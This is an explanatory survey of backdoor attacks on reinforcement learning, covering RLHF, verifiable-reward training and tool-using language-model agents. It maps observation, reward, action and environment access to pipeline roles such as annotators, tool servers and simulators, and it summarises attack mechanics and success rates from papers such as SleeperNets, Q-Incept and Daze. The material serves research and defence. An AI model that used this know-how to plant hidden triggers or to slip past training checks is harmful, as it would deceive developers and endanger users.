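# Backdoor Attacks on RLHF and Language-Model Agent Training, by Level of Attacker Access

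## What do observation, reward, action and environment access mean when a language model is trained?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developers intend, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Large language models, which generate text one small unit (a token) at a time, can also have backdoors. The trigger might be an odd word in a user's request, and the planted behaviour might be answering dangerous questions, writing insecure code, or calling a server that the attacker runs.

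Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Later stages, together called post-training, turn that network into a usable product. Many of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Post-training also involves many outsiders. Annotators compare answers, companies sell datasets, volunteers publish grading code, and other people operate the tools that models practise with. An attacker could have any of these roles, and what the attacker can do depends heavily on which one.

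Work on backdoors in reinforcement learning started with agents that play video games or steer robots. Researchers sort attacks on these agents by whether the attacker can reach the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment during training. These terms have fairly obvious meanings for a robot, but they need defining for a program that only writes text.

### Success with the trigger, normal behaviour without it

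Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, a study of agents that navigate, drive, trade stocks and play games, describe the attacker as pursuing two competing objectives. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives probabilities to actions. Write $\pi$ for the policy that clean training would produce and $\pi^+$ for the one that comes out of tampered training. Let $s$ be a situation, $\delta(s)$ the same situation with the trigger added, and $a^+$ the action the attacker wants. Attack success means making the following as large as possible:

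$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right]$$

This is the average probability of the target action when the trigger is present. Attack stealth means making a second quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\right]$$

Here $V$ is a policy's expected total reward from a given situation onwards in the untampered task. An agent with a stealthy backdoor performs about as well on that task as a clean agent would.

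Both aims apply to language models too, but they are harder to measure. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers to any request. Thousands of different responses would qualify, so there is no single target action to count, and the paper scores responses with a separate model trained on clean data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. It also measures stealth in two ways: whether the model still refuses harmful requests when no trigger is present, and whether it still does well on ordinary benchmarks. A backdoored model could pass either check and fail the other.

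The poisoning rate is the share of training data or time steps that the attacker alters. The rates below 0.05% in *SleeperNets* are shares of time steps in a simulator, while the roughly 2% that Guo and colleagues use is a share of training prompts, so they are not directly comparable.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes, which have states (the current situation), actions (what the agent can do), rewards (a score for what happens) and transitions (how an action leads from one state to the next). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a thermostat that is meant to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0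 otherwise. The transitions are determined by the physics of the room, which warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, but over many episodes it gradually shifts towards the switching pattern that earned the most reward.

The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is a product of the starting state, the policy's choices and the world's responses:

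$$\Pr(\tau) = \Pr(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times T(s_0, a_0 \to s_1) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times T(s_1, a_1 \to s_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $T$ is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to the next.

Suppose an attacker wants the heater to switch on whenever the temperature reading carries a certain fault code. The attacker can interfere in four places.

- **Observation access** is the power to change what the policy sees in training. The attacker adds the fault code to some readings and leaves the real temperature alone.
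- **Reward access** is the power to change the score, either directly or through the labels, model or code that produce it. The attacker pays a point for "on" whenever the code is showing.
- **Action access** is the power to replace or supply the outputs from which the policy learns. The attacker flips the switch to "on" after the policy has chosen "off", or edits the log afterwards so that it reads "on".
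- **Environment access** is the power to change how the world responds to the policy's actions. The attacker rewires the heater so that, if the policy ignores the code, the heater behaves erratically for the next hour. The thermostat then earns less, although nobody touched the score.

Observation access is usually the first requirement, because a policy cannot learn to associate a trigger with anything unless the trigger appears in training. *SleeperNets* compares five attacks, all of which require observation access but differ in what other access they need. The comparison also has a column for access to the decision process itself. At least for BadRL, one of the five attacks, this is weaker than environment access. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's task to work out where the target action would do the most damage, but does not need to be able to change the environment.

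### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first version of ChatGPT, begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Next, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. These preference pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

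Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_c$ the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one the person rejected. Lambert gives the reward model's loss, the quantity that its training makes small, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A dishonest annotator who swaps "chosen" and "rejected" reverses that push for the pair. The loss is calculated the same way whether a label is malicious or reflects an honest but unusual opinion.

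The policy then trains against the reward model. It produces rollouts (in this setting, one complete response each), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update. It estimates the advantage of each token, meaning how much better things turned out than a separate value network predicted, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. Once the new probability differs from the old one by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction,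 the objective goes flat and gives no incentive to move it further. A single very high reward therefore cannot move the policy very far in one update, so an attacker generally needs the poisoned situation to occur many times.

Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, used around 10,000 examples for SFT, preference comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for PPO. One percent of the comparison prompts is 330.

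Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and the rollouts and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy therefore learns from the text in the dataset, not from responses it generates during training as it does under PPO, so whoever supplies that text supplies the outputs as well as the labels.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program, called a verifier (Verma, 2026, in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*). For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For a coding problem, it runs unit tests, which feed the submitted code known inputs and check the results. The usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

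Most such training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage comes from a comparison with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of the eight answers in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result, so a harmful sentence beside a correct sum gets the same positive advantage as the sum.

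Under this formula, if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A poisoned prompt is therefore useful to an attacker only when the planted behaviour appears in some rollouts but not others. Rewards count relative to the group, so changing one answer's reward also changes the other answers' advantages. If the attacker gets a single wrong answer marked as right, the advantage of each of the two answers that were actually right drops from 1.73 to 1.29. Lambert notes that RLVR can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, where SFT usually makes one or two passes, and this repetition adds to both effects.

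### Training agents that use tools

Both loops so far end when the model stops writing. An agent instead writes a request to a tool, such as a search engine, code interpreter or database, reads the result, and continues. In the notation of *A²TGPO* (2026), the policy produces a segment $y_1$, the tool environment returns an observation $o_1$, the policy produces $y_2$, and so on until a final answer.

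Suppose the task is to write a database query that answers a business question. The question is the prompt $x$. In $y_1$ the model reasons that it does not know the column names and calls a tool to list them. The list is $o_1$. In $y_2$ the model drafts a query and runs it, and the rows that come back are $o_2$. They look wrong, so in $y_3$ the model corrects the query and submits it as its answer. Only now does a grader assign a reward, which has to serve for the whole episode:

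$$x \rightarrow y_1 \rightarrow o_1 \rightarrow y_2 \rightarrow o_2 \rightarrow y_3 \rightarrow r$$

The sequence mixes text that the model wrote with text that it did not. Developers deal with this by loss masking. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models on database tasks of this kind, gives every token a mask value $m_j$: 1 if the policy wrote it and 0 if a tool returned it. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

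$$\sum_j m_j\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(z_j \mid z_{<j})$$

where $z_j$ is the $j$-th token of the episode and $z_{<j}$ is everything before it. The model's reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer all enter the sum. The column names and the returned rows do not, so the policy is under no pressure to memorise the contents of the database.

Masking also affects stability. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports training a three-billion-parameter model to use several tools, with and without the mask. Without the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. This contrasts with earlier findings for a single tool, and the authors suspect that feedback from several tools at once makes training much less stable.

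Masking does not protect the model from a malicious tool. A tool's reply has $m_j = 0$, but it remains part of $z_{<j}$ for every token that follows, so the policy learns how to act after reading a reply even though it never learns to produce one. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, point out a more direct way for a tool to influence training. If the model copies part of the reply into its own answer, the copied words become its own tokens, and training reinforces them along with the rest.

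### Where each kind of access sits

With the three loops laid out, each level of access corresponds to concrete parts of a training pipeline.

| Access | RLHF | RLVR | Agent training | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | Prompts in the preference data and in the PPO prompt set | Problem statements | Task instructions, tool descriptions, text altered between the tool and the model | Annotators who write prompts; uploaders of public datasets |
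| **Reward** | Preference labels; the reward model's weights or code | Answer keys, unit tests, the code that extracts answers | The grader of the finished task | Annotators and labelling firms; publishers of reward models; maintainers of grading code |
| **Action** | SFT examples; both responses in a DPO pair; responses swapped before the PPO update | Worked solutions for SFT; rollouts from outside machines | Recorded tool-use episodes; altered tool calls | Writers of examples; suppliers of a teacher model; operators of rollout machines |
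| **Environment** | Almost nothing in a single turn; a simulated user in longer chats | Nothing, unless the model can run code before answering | What a tool does and returns; the files, websites and databases behind it | Operators of tool servers; developers of simulators; cloud providers |

Most of the holders in the last column already exist as ordinary suppliers. Lambert mentions NVIDIA models whose preference data came partly from the company Scale AI, and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which anyone can offer a tool server to a model. He also lists INTELLECT-2, which in 2025 became the first publicly documented training run to spread reinforcement learning over machines around the world. In such a run, strangers may own the computers that generate rollouts. Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who slips a malicious dataset into the victim's training data. A developer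 who relies on these suppliers trusts them at a particular level of access, which does not imply that they are untrustworthy.

Real attackers seldom have all the access that a cell of the table describes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) raises this problem for robots, where an attacker may be able to put a printed pattern in front of the camera but have no influence on the other sensors. Similarly, someone who plants text on a web page that a language model reads controls that passage of the model's input, but not the developer's instructions or the user's question.

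### Reading, writing and timing

Each level of access also comes in two strengths, read and write. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on malicious robot simulators, separates read access to rewards (observing them) from write access (altering them). Earlier attacks needed both. Attackers used write access to reward the target action and read access to see which of the agent's actions had led to high or low returns. But many simulators receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code computes the reward elsewhere. The developer of such a simulator can neither read nor alter rewards, and the paper's attack, Daze, works without doing either.

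Language-model attackers tend to have an unusual mix of read and write access. An annotator can write labels but never sees the scores that the finished reward model gives during PPO. A tool server can log every request, which gives its operator read access to training prompts that the developer may regard as secret. Attackers can also make up for missing read access more easily than in robotics, because many models and datasets are public. Guo and colleagues cannot see the victim's model, so they test candidate prompts on a set of open models and keep those that look most promising. Lai and colleagues cannot see the victim's training data, so they search public datasets for phrases that are likely to recur in it. They use such a phrase as the trigger, which then appears in the victim's own clean data during reinforcement learning. Their attack is an exception to the rule that a backdoor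 requires observation access during reinforcement learning, although the attacker did have to poison an earlier stage.

Attackers also differ in when they act, and *SleeperNets* introduced the terms inner loop and outer loop for this difference. An inner-loop attacker acts step by step while the episode is running. The attacker sees the current state, must decide at once whether to insert the trigger, then observes the agent's action and adjusts the reward, without knowing how the episode will end. An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode is over, then looks at the complete record and edits it before the learning algorithm uses it.

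The difference is clearest for actions. TrojDRL, an early attack on game-playing agents, can override an action before it takes effect, which changes the course of the game. The attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites actions in the finished record, so the agent learns from moves that never happened. Editing records lets the attacker make better-informed choices but requires a deeper intrusion. According to the simulator paper, it often takes malware with access to the training machine's memory.

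A tool server is an inner-loop attacker because it receives one call, has to answer it, and cannot go back and change the prompt. A compromised machine that generates rollouts and sends them to the trainer is in the outer-loop position, since it handles whole episodes before the update. The reward model in RLHF falls somewhere between the two, since it receives a complete response but can only attach a number to it. Many attackers of language models fit neither term because they finish their work before the run begins. Annotators, dataset uploaders and writers of SFT examples have to predict what the policy will do, since they cannot react to it.

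### Cases that test the mapping

In the pipeline that Rando and Tramèr attack, a single annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses from the model and marks the better one. Writing the prompt gives the annotator observation access. Ranking the responses gives indirect reward access, because the rankings shape the reward model that scores the policy's outputs. The annotator cannot choose what the two responses contain, and cannot label anything the policy writes during PPO. This classification depends on the developer's choices. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO. If the developer used fresh prompts instead, the trigger would be missing from the stage where the policy learns from the reward model. The developer could also split the two kinds of access by having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. In Rando and Tramèr's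 experiments, the SFT stage imitated the preferred responses from the poisoned data, which gave the simulated attacker a little action access. They did this for simplicity and report that the attack works without it.

Guo and colleagues describe their attack as one that poisons only prompts and leaves the verifier alone, which makes it observation access. But an attacker who contributes problems to an RLVR dataset also supplies their answers, and could supply false ones, which would be reward access. The attacker therefore holds reward access that the attack does not use, since the answers it supplies are correct. A defence that inspects answer keys would not stop this attack.

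*The teacher model.* Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student imitates responses the teacher writes, so the teacher's supplier has action access. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert describes as a popular final stage in recent training recipes, the student writes the response and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. This gives the supplier a form of reward access that is finer than any reward model's, because each token gets its own score. In the recipes Lambert describes, the developers train the specialist teachers themselves. A developer who used an outside teacher would give its supplier a great deal of control.

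In ordinary single-turn RLHF, environment access gives an attacker almost nothing to act on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that in text generation, the next state is always the current text with the new action appended. An attacker who interfered with this step would be changing either what the policy wrote, which is action access, or what it reads next, which is observation access. Many treatments count the whole response as one action, with a single reward and no next state. Environment access becomes meaningful once something other than the policy contributes to the text, such as a simulated user in a longer conversation or, far more often, a tool.

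A code sandbox is an isolated computer on which a model's code can run safely. If the sandbox runs unit tests on the model's final answer, it is part of the verifier, and tampering with it is reward access. If the model can use it to try out code before giving a final answer, it is part of the environment, and tampering with it is environment access. The same software can do both jobs, and a developer who uses one sandbox for both gives its supplier both kinds of access.

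A tool's reply is an observation to the policy. An attacker who intercepts the reply and inserts a phrase has observation access, while one who controls the tool has environment access, even if the only visible effect is a changed reply, because they control how the environment responds to the policy's actions. Over a longer episode, intercepting a message changes one observation, but an attacker who controls the tool can vary its replies depending on what the model asks, delete a file the model will need later, or make the tool work normally until a trigger appears.

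Access to the environment alone can let an attacker influence which behavior earns reward. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the attacker cannot touch the reinforcement-learning data, the reward function or the training loop, but runs an outside server that the model can contact. The server returns correct answers, so rollouts in which the model consults it earn more reward from an untampered grader, and training makes the model consult it more. The effect resembles reward access, but it comes entirely from the environment. Checking the grader for tampering would turn up nothing, because it still scores the answers correctly.

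## What did each level of access achieve in classic deep reinforcement learning?

This research began with game-playing and robot-steering agents that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the policy. The first attackers could rewrite an agent's observations, its rewards and sometimes its actions. In one of the newest papers, the attacker can only change how a simulator responds, yet the agent still takes the target action in more than 90% of triggered situations on most tasks.

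### TrojDRL: observations, rewards and sometimes actions

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues described an early and much-copied attack on agents learning five Atari games. The trigger was a grey three-by-three-pixel square in a corner of the screen that doesn't affect play. In the weaker form of the attack, the attacker can change observations and rewards but can only read actions. At chosen moments, the attacker adds the square to the screen, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent picks the target action and −1 otherwise. In the stronger form, the attacker also overrides the agent's choice, forcing the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the other half. A company that trains agents for clients might use the stronger form, while someone who has hacked the client's simulator might use the weaker one.

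The penalty matters as much as the bonus, because the training algorithm responds to an action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's choices. Ignoring later rewards, suppose the agent has nine actions, tries them equally often, and earns +1 for any of them whenever the square is showing. Then $Q$ and $V$ are both 1, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns only to expect reward when it sees the square. If the eight actions other than the target earn −1 instead, $V$ falls to −0.78, so the target action's advantage is 1.78 and every other action's is −0.22. When Kiourti and colleagues left out this penalty in the game Breakout, the attack failed.

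With both rewards in place, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, was enough. The agents played normally when the square was absent and chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when it was present. To measure the damage, the authors kept the trigger on screen and counted the frames until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, a clean agent lasted 822 frames on average, while the backdoored agents lasted 24 under the stronger attack and 27 under the weaker one. The effect was much smaller in Crazy Climber, where the average fell from 664 frames to 423 under the stronger attack. Overriding actions added little in most of the games, but in Space Invaders it cut the average from 140 frames to 75.

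In Breakout, poisoning 20,000 steps worked when the attacker spread them evenly across training, but failed when the attacker bunched them at the beginning, middle or end. Poisoning a million steps prevented the agent from learning the game.

### Why a fixed reward carries no guarantee

TrojDRL's bonus and penalty are the same size in every situation, but the reward lost by taking the target action varies. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a point in the next step is worth 0.99 now. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple task with two actions. One ends the episode with no reward, and the other leads to a situation that gives one point per step forever, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 points.

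Suppose the attacker wants the agent to end the episode whenever it sees the trigger, and gives a reward of $+c$ for obeying and $-c$ for refusing. Obeying is worth $c$ and refusing is worth $99 - c$, so the attack works only if $c$ is more than 49.5. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the threshold rises to about 500. An attacker who does not know the task cannot tell how large $c$ must be.

Making the bonus very large does not always work either. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues construct two small tasks in which a fixed bonus $c$ fails at any size. In the first, taking the target action returns $c$, while refusing it returns more than $2c$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5, so raising the bonus also raises the value of refusing. The second offers a fast route and a slow route to a finish line. Extra reward in triggered situations makes the slow route yield a higher return, so the agent learns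 to take it and its ordinary performance suffers.

The problem also shows up in experiments. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of fixed rewards on 38 combinations of task, trigger and target action, and found no single value that worked for all of them. Larger backdoor rewards tended to strengthen the backdoor and weaken the agent's normal performance. The UNIDOOR attack monitors both and adjusts the reward during training.

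### SleeperNets: rewards calculated after the episode

SleeperNets replaces the fixed bonus with one that depends on what happened next. The attacker reads complete episodes and writes observations and rewards, but leaves actions alone. In a triggered situation, the new reward is

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it did not, and $s'$ is the situation that followed. The total value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the second term cancels:

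$$r' + \gamma V(s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$$

In the two-action task, refusing earns a reward of −99 followed by a future worth 99, for a total of 0, while obeying earns a total of 1. The value of the agent's future no longer affects which action earns more.

This change gives a triggered situation an artificial value, so the agent might learn to seek out or avoid the situations that come before it. To prevent this, the attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier by the discounted difference between the situation's value without the trigger and its value with it. Ordinary situations then keep the values they had before the attack.

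Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the tampered task. A policy is optimal in triggered situations if and only if it always takes the target action there. It is optimal in ordinary situations if and only if it is optimal in the original task. Since training algorithms push towards an optimal policy, running the victim's algorithm advances both of the attacker's aims. However, the guarantee applies in the limit, and a real training run only approximates an optimal policy. The attacker also does not know $V$ and estimates it by adding up the rewards the agent goes on to collect, so the attack has to wait for the episode to finish.

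The SleeperNets paper tested its attack on six tasks with agents trained by PPO. It compared the attack with a version of TrojDRL that doesn't change the agent's actions and a version of BadRL (which picks the most damaging moments to poison) that uses a hand-made trigger. SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate on all six tasks, and its agents earned at least 96.5% of a clean agent's reward. TrojDRL came close on two Atari games, Breakout (99.8%) and Q\*bert (98.4%), but reached only 57.2% on Highway Merge, a simple driving task. In a car-racing game it reached 73.0% and cut the agent's normal reward to about a quarter. Testing on Atari games had made poisoning with fixed rewards look more reliable than it is.

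The attacker could also stop poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, which reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in a Bitcoin-trading task. But the attacker must be able to set rewards of any size, because $V(s')$ has no upper limit that holds across tasks.

### Q-Incept: ordinary rewards, false actions

Many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards. Rewards in Q\*bert normally lie between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A developer could clip these values or detect them with a one-line check for rewards outside the possible range. In the two-action task, a clipped bonus is worth at most 1, while future rewards are worth 99.

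Forcing the agent to take the target action, as the stronger version of TrojDRL does, would not solve this problem. The agent would take the action more often, but the episode would still end with nothing each time.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the record instead. The attack, called Q-Incept, reads completed episodes and trains its own network to estimate how good each action was. At steps where the agent's action turned out well, it adds the trigger to the observation and relabels the action as the target action. In the two-action task, the agent chose the profitable option, but its record shows the trigger, the episode-ending action, and then 99 points of future reward. With a bonus of 1, the target action appears to be worth 100 and the alternative 99. The attack also adds the trigger at steps where a non-target action turned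 out badly, and leaves those labels unchanged.

Q-Incept therefore needs more write access than SleeperNets, because it changes observations, actions and rewards. However, it keeps every reward within the range seen in normal play. The paper proves the same two results for an idealised version: the target action is optimal in every triggered situation, and optimal behaviour elsewhere does not change. The practical version relies on an estimate of which actions were good.

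The experiments held all three attacks to the natural range of rewards. They gave these success rates:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
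| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout stands out because the target action was standing still, which a player can often do for several frames without penalty, so a small bonus is enough to teach it. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game, and limited rewards could not make up for that. Highway Merge was the hardest task, even for Q-Incept with a tenth of all steps poisoned. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker could not punish agents for failing to take the target action, and agents learned the task very quickly.

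To check which part of the attack made it succeed, the authors removed only the relabelling. The success rate on CAGE-2 then fell below 5%.

### Tampered components and edited weights

All three attacks assume that the attacker has access to the training process. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, studied two ways to get a similar result with less access. TrojanentRL hides the attack in a rollout buffer, the software that stores an agent's experience until the next update. The buffer alters observations and rewards much as TrojDRL does, but the attacker only has to publish it as a free component and wait for someone to download it. Retraining the agent from scratch does not help if the developer uses the same buffer again.

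InfrectroRL needs no access to training, because the attacker directly edits the weights of a trained network. The attacker chooses one neuron in each layer to carry the signal. The first responds only to the trigger's pixels, the later ones amplify its output, and the last suppresses every action but the target. This access doesn't fit the scheme of observations, rewards, actions and environment, because the agent has already finished learning.

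In tests on six Atari games, InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99% of the time, while TrojanentRL's success rate ranged from 23.5% in Space Invaders to 100% in Beam Rider. Vyas and colleagues also tested TrojDRL as a baseline and measured success rates of only 26.9% in Breakout and 32.9% in Q\*bert, far below the 99% or more reported in the TrojDRL paper. TrojDRL had succeeded at least 98% of the time in both games in the *SleeperNets* experiments, so the low figures may come from differences in implementation. These low figures make the claim that TrojanentRL matches TrojDRL less informative, since both attacks did poorly in the same three games.

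### SCAB: an opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker needs no access to the training machine if they can take part in training as another player. Developers often download agents for their own agent to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB), in which one of these downloaded agents is malicious. That agent sees only what any player would see and affects training only through its own legal moves.

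The opponent contains two policies, one trained to win and the other to lose as quickly as possible. It normally plays to win, but occasionally gives the trigger, which in the experiments is to do nothing for four moves in a row. A small detector then uses changes on the screen to identify the victim's response. If the victim performed the planted behaviour, such as standing still for four moves, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then goes back to playing to win. The victim therefore earns more points by responding to the trigger as planned, even though nobody has altered its score.

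Liu and colleagues tested this on three two-player Atari games, with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. The probability of starting a trigger was 3%, which they describe as corrupting 3% of the data. They report a peak success rate of over 90%, but only one of the twelve combinations reached it (91.3%, in the boxing game with PPO and a network with memory). The lowest rate was 31.4%, in Pong. Networks with memory were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because the reward for the planted behaviour arrives later. Boxing also gives the opponent more influence than Pong does, since a boxer must constantly respond to the other player.

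In the most vulnerable combination, an opponent that spent 30% of its time giving the trigger cut the victim's average score from 82.6 to 13.1. BackdooRL, an older attack in which the attacker builds the victim's policy directly, activated its backdoor 93.6% of the time in the same setting. The opponent, a much weaker attacker, did nearly as well there, although the results for Pong suggest that this depends on how closely the players interact.

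SCAB also has a practical weakness. The malicious opponent has to track its own score and switch between policies, which takes program code in addition to a neural network. A developer who inspected the download might notice that code.

### Daze: a simulator that stops listening

Unlike SCAB, Daze does not require the attacker to know what counts as success in the agent's task. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues assume that the developer of a malicious simulator does not know what tasks customers will use it for. The attacker can see the agent's actions, change superficial details of its observations, and change what happens next.

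The attack works as follows:

1. At a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It removes the trigger and shows the same situation again, so the agent can choose as it normally would.
3. If the agent does anything else, it becomes "dazed". For a number of steps, the simulator ignores the agent's choices and carries out random actions.
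4. While this lasts, the simulator marks the observations in some way, for example with added noise. It then hands control back.

The simulator's physics stay the same, and the customer's code scores every step correctly, including steps with random actions. Because random actions usually score badly, the attacker can use them as a punishment in almost any task without knowing anything about it.

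Suppose the thermostat from the previous section earns 0.9 points a minute by choosing sensibly and 0.4 by switching the heater at random. It loses about four points if it ignores the trigger and spends eight minutes dazed, but nothing if it takes the target action. The target action may be terrible in the real world, but training never exposes the thermostat to its consequences.

This reasoning depends on random behaviour being worse than chosen behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every situation,

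$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{uniform}}\left[Q_\pi(s,a')\right]$$

In words, following the policy gives a higher expected return than taking one random action and then following the policy. They assume that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better in every situation. This assumption can break down at a fork between two equally long roads, where a random choice doesn't reduce the return. They argue that the attack should still work in such tasks, as long as the agent can later reach a situation where random actions do reduce it.

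Under this assumption, they prove two theorems. First, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered situation, because any other action leads to a period of random actions. Second, any such policy is also optimal in the original task. A policy that always takes the target action when triggered is never dazed, so apart from the trigger's brief appearances, the tampered simulator behaves exactly like the original for that policy. As with SleeperNets, the theorems describe optimal policies, and only experiments can show how close a normal training run gets to one.

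The experiments included three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. An action counted as a success if each of its components was within 0.2 of the target. The table gives success rates for agents trained by PPO:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Daze | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 1% | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
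| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 1% | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 1% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger (Atari) | 0.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman (Atari) | 0.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 98.5% |

On Atari, where the older attacks had full control of the rewards, Daze came within a few points of SleeperNets without access to any rewards. Q-Incept, tested only on Atari, scored between 99.2% and 100%. Daze's lead on MuJoCo is harder to interpret because the older attacks were designed for short lists of actions and had to be adapted to continuous actions. Their poor results may reflect that adaptation more than the value of reward access.

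The poisoning rates also leave out the dazed steps, which added at most 0.23% of steps on Atari but 2% in Half Cheetah, twice the stated rate. The length of the daze mattered more than the frequency of the trigger. In Hopper at a 1% poisoning rate, success rose from 40% with the shortest daze setting to 96% with the longest. Success also varied with the training algorithm. Daze was almost perfect against agents trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, but against DQN, an older algorithm, it reached only 74% success in Breakout until the authors raised the poisoning rate to 1%.

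Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned policies from the simulator to real robots with depth cameras. One drove a small wheeled robot across an intersection while avoiding another robot. The other had a larger robot carry a ball to a table. In simulation, the backdoors had worked 92.3% and 93.2% of the time. On the real robots, the trigger made the first accelerate into a collision and the second turn sharply left, crash and drop the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe these are the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to cause harmful behaviour in physical robots. Their evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, which shows that the transfer is possible but not how often it would succeed. They had also built the simulated and real rooms to match closely.

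### Premises that the results share

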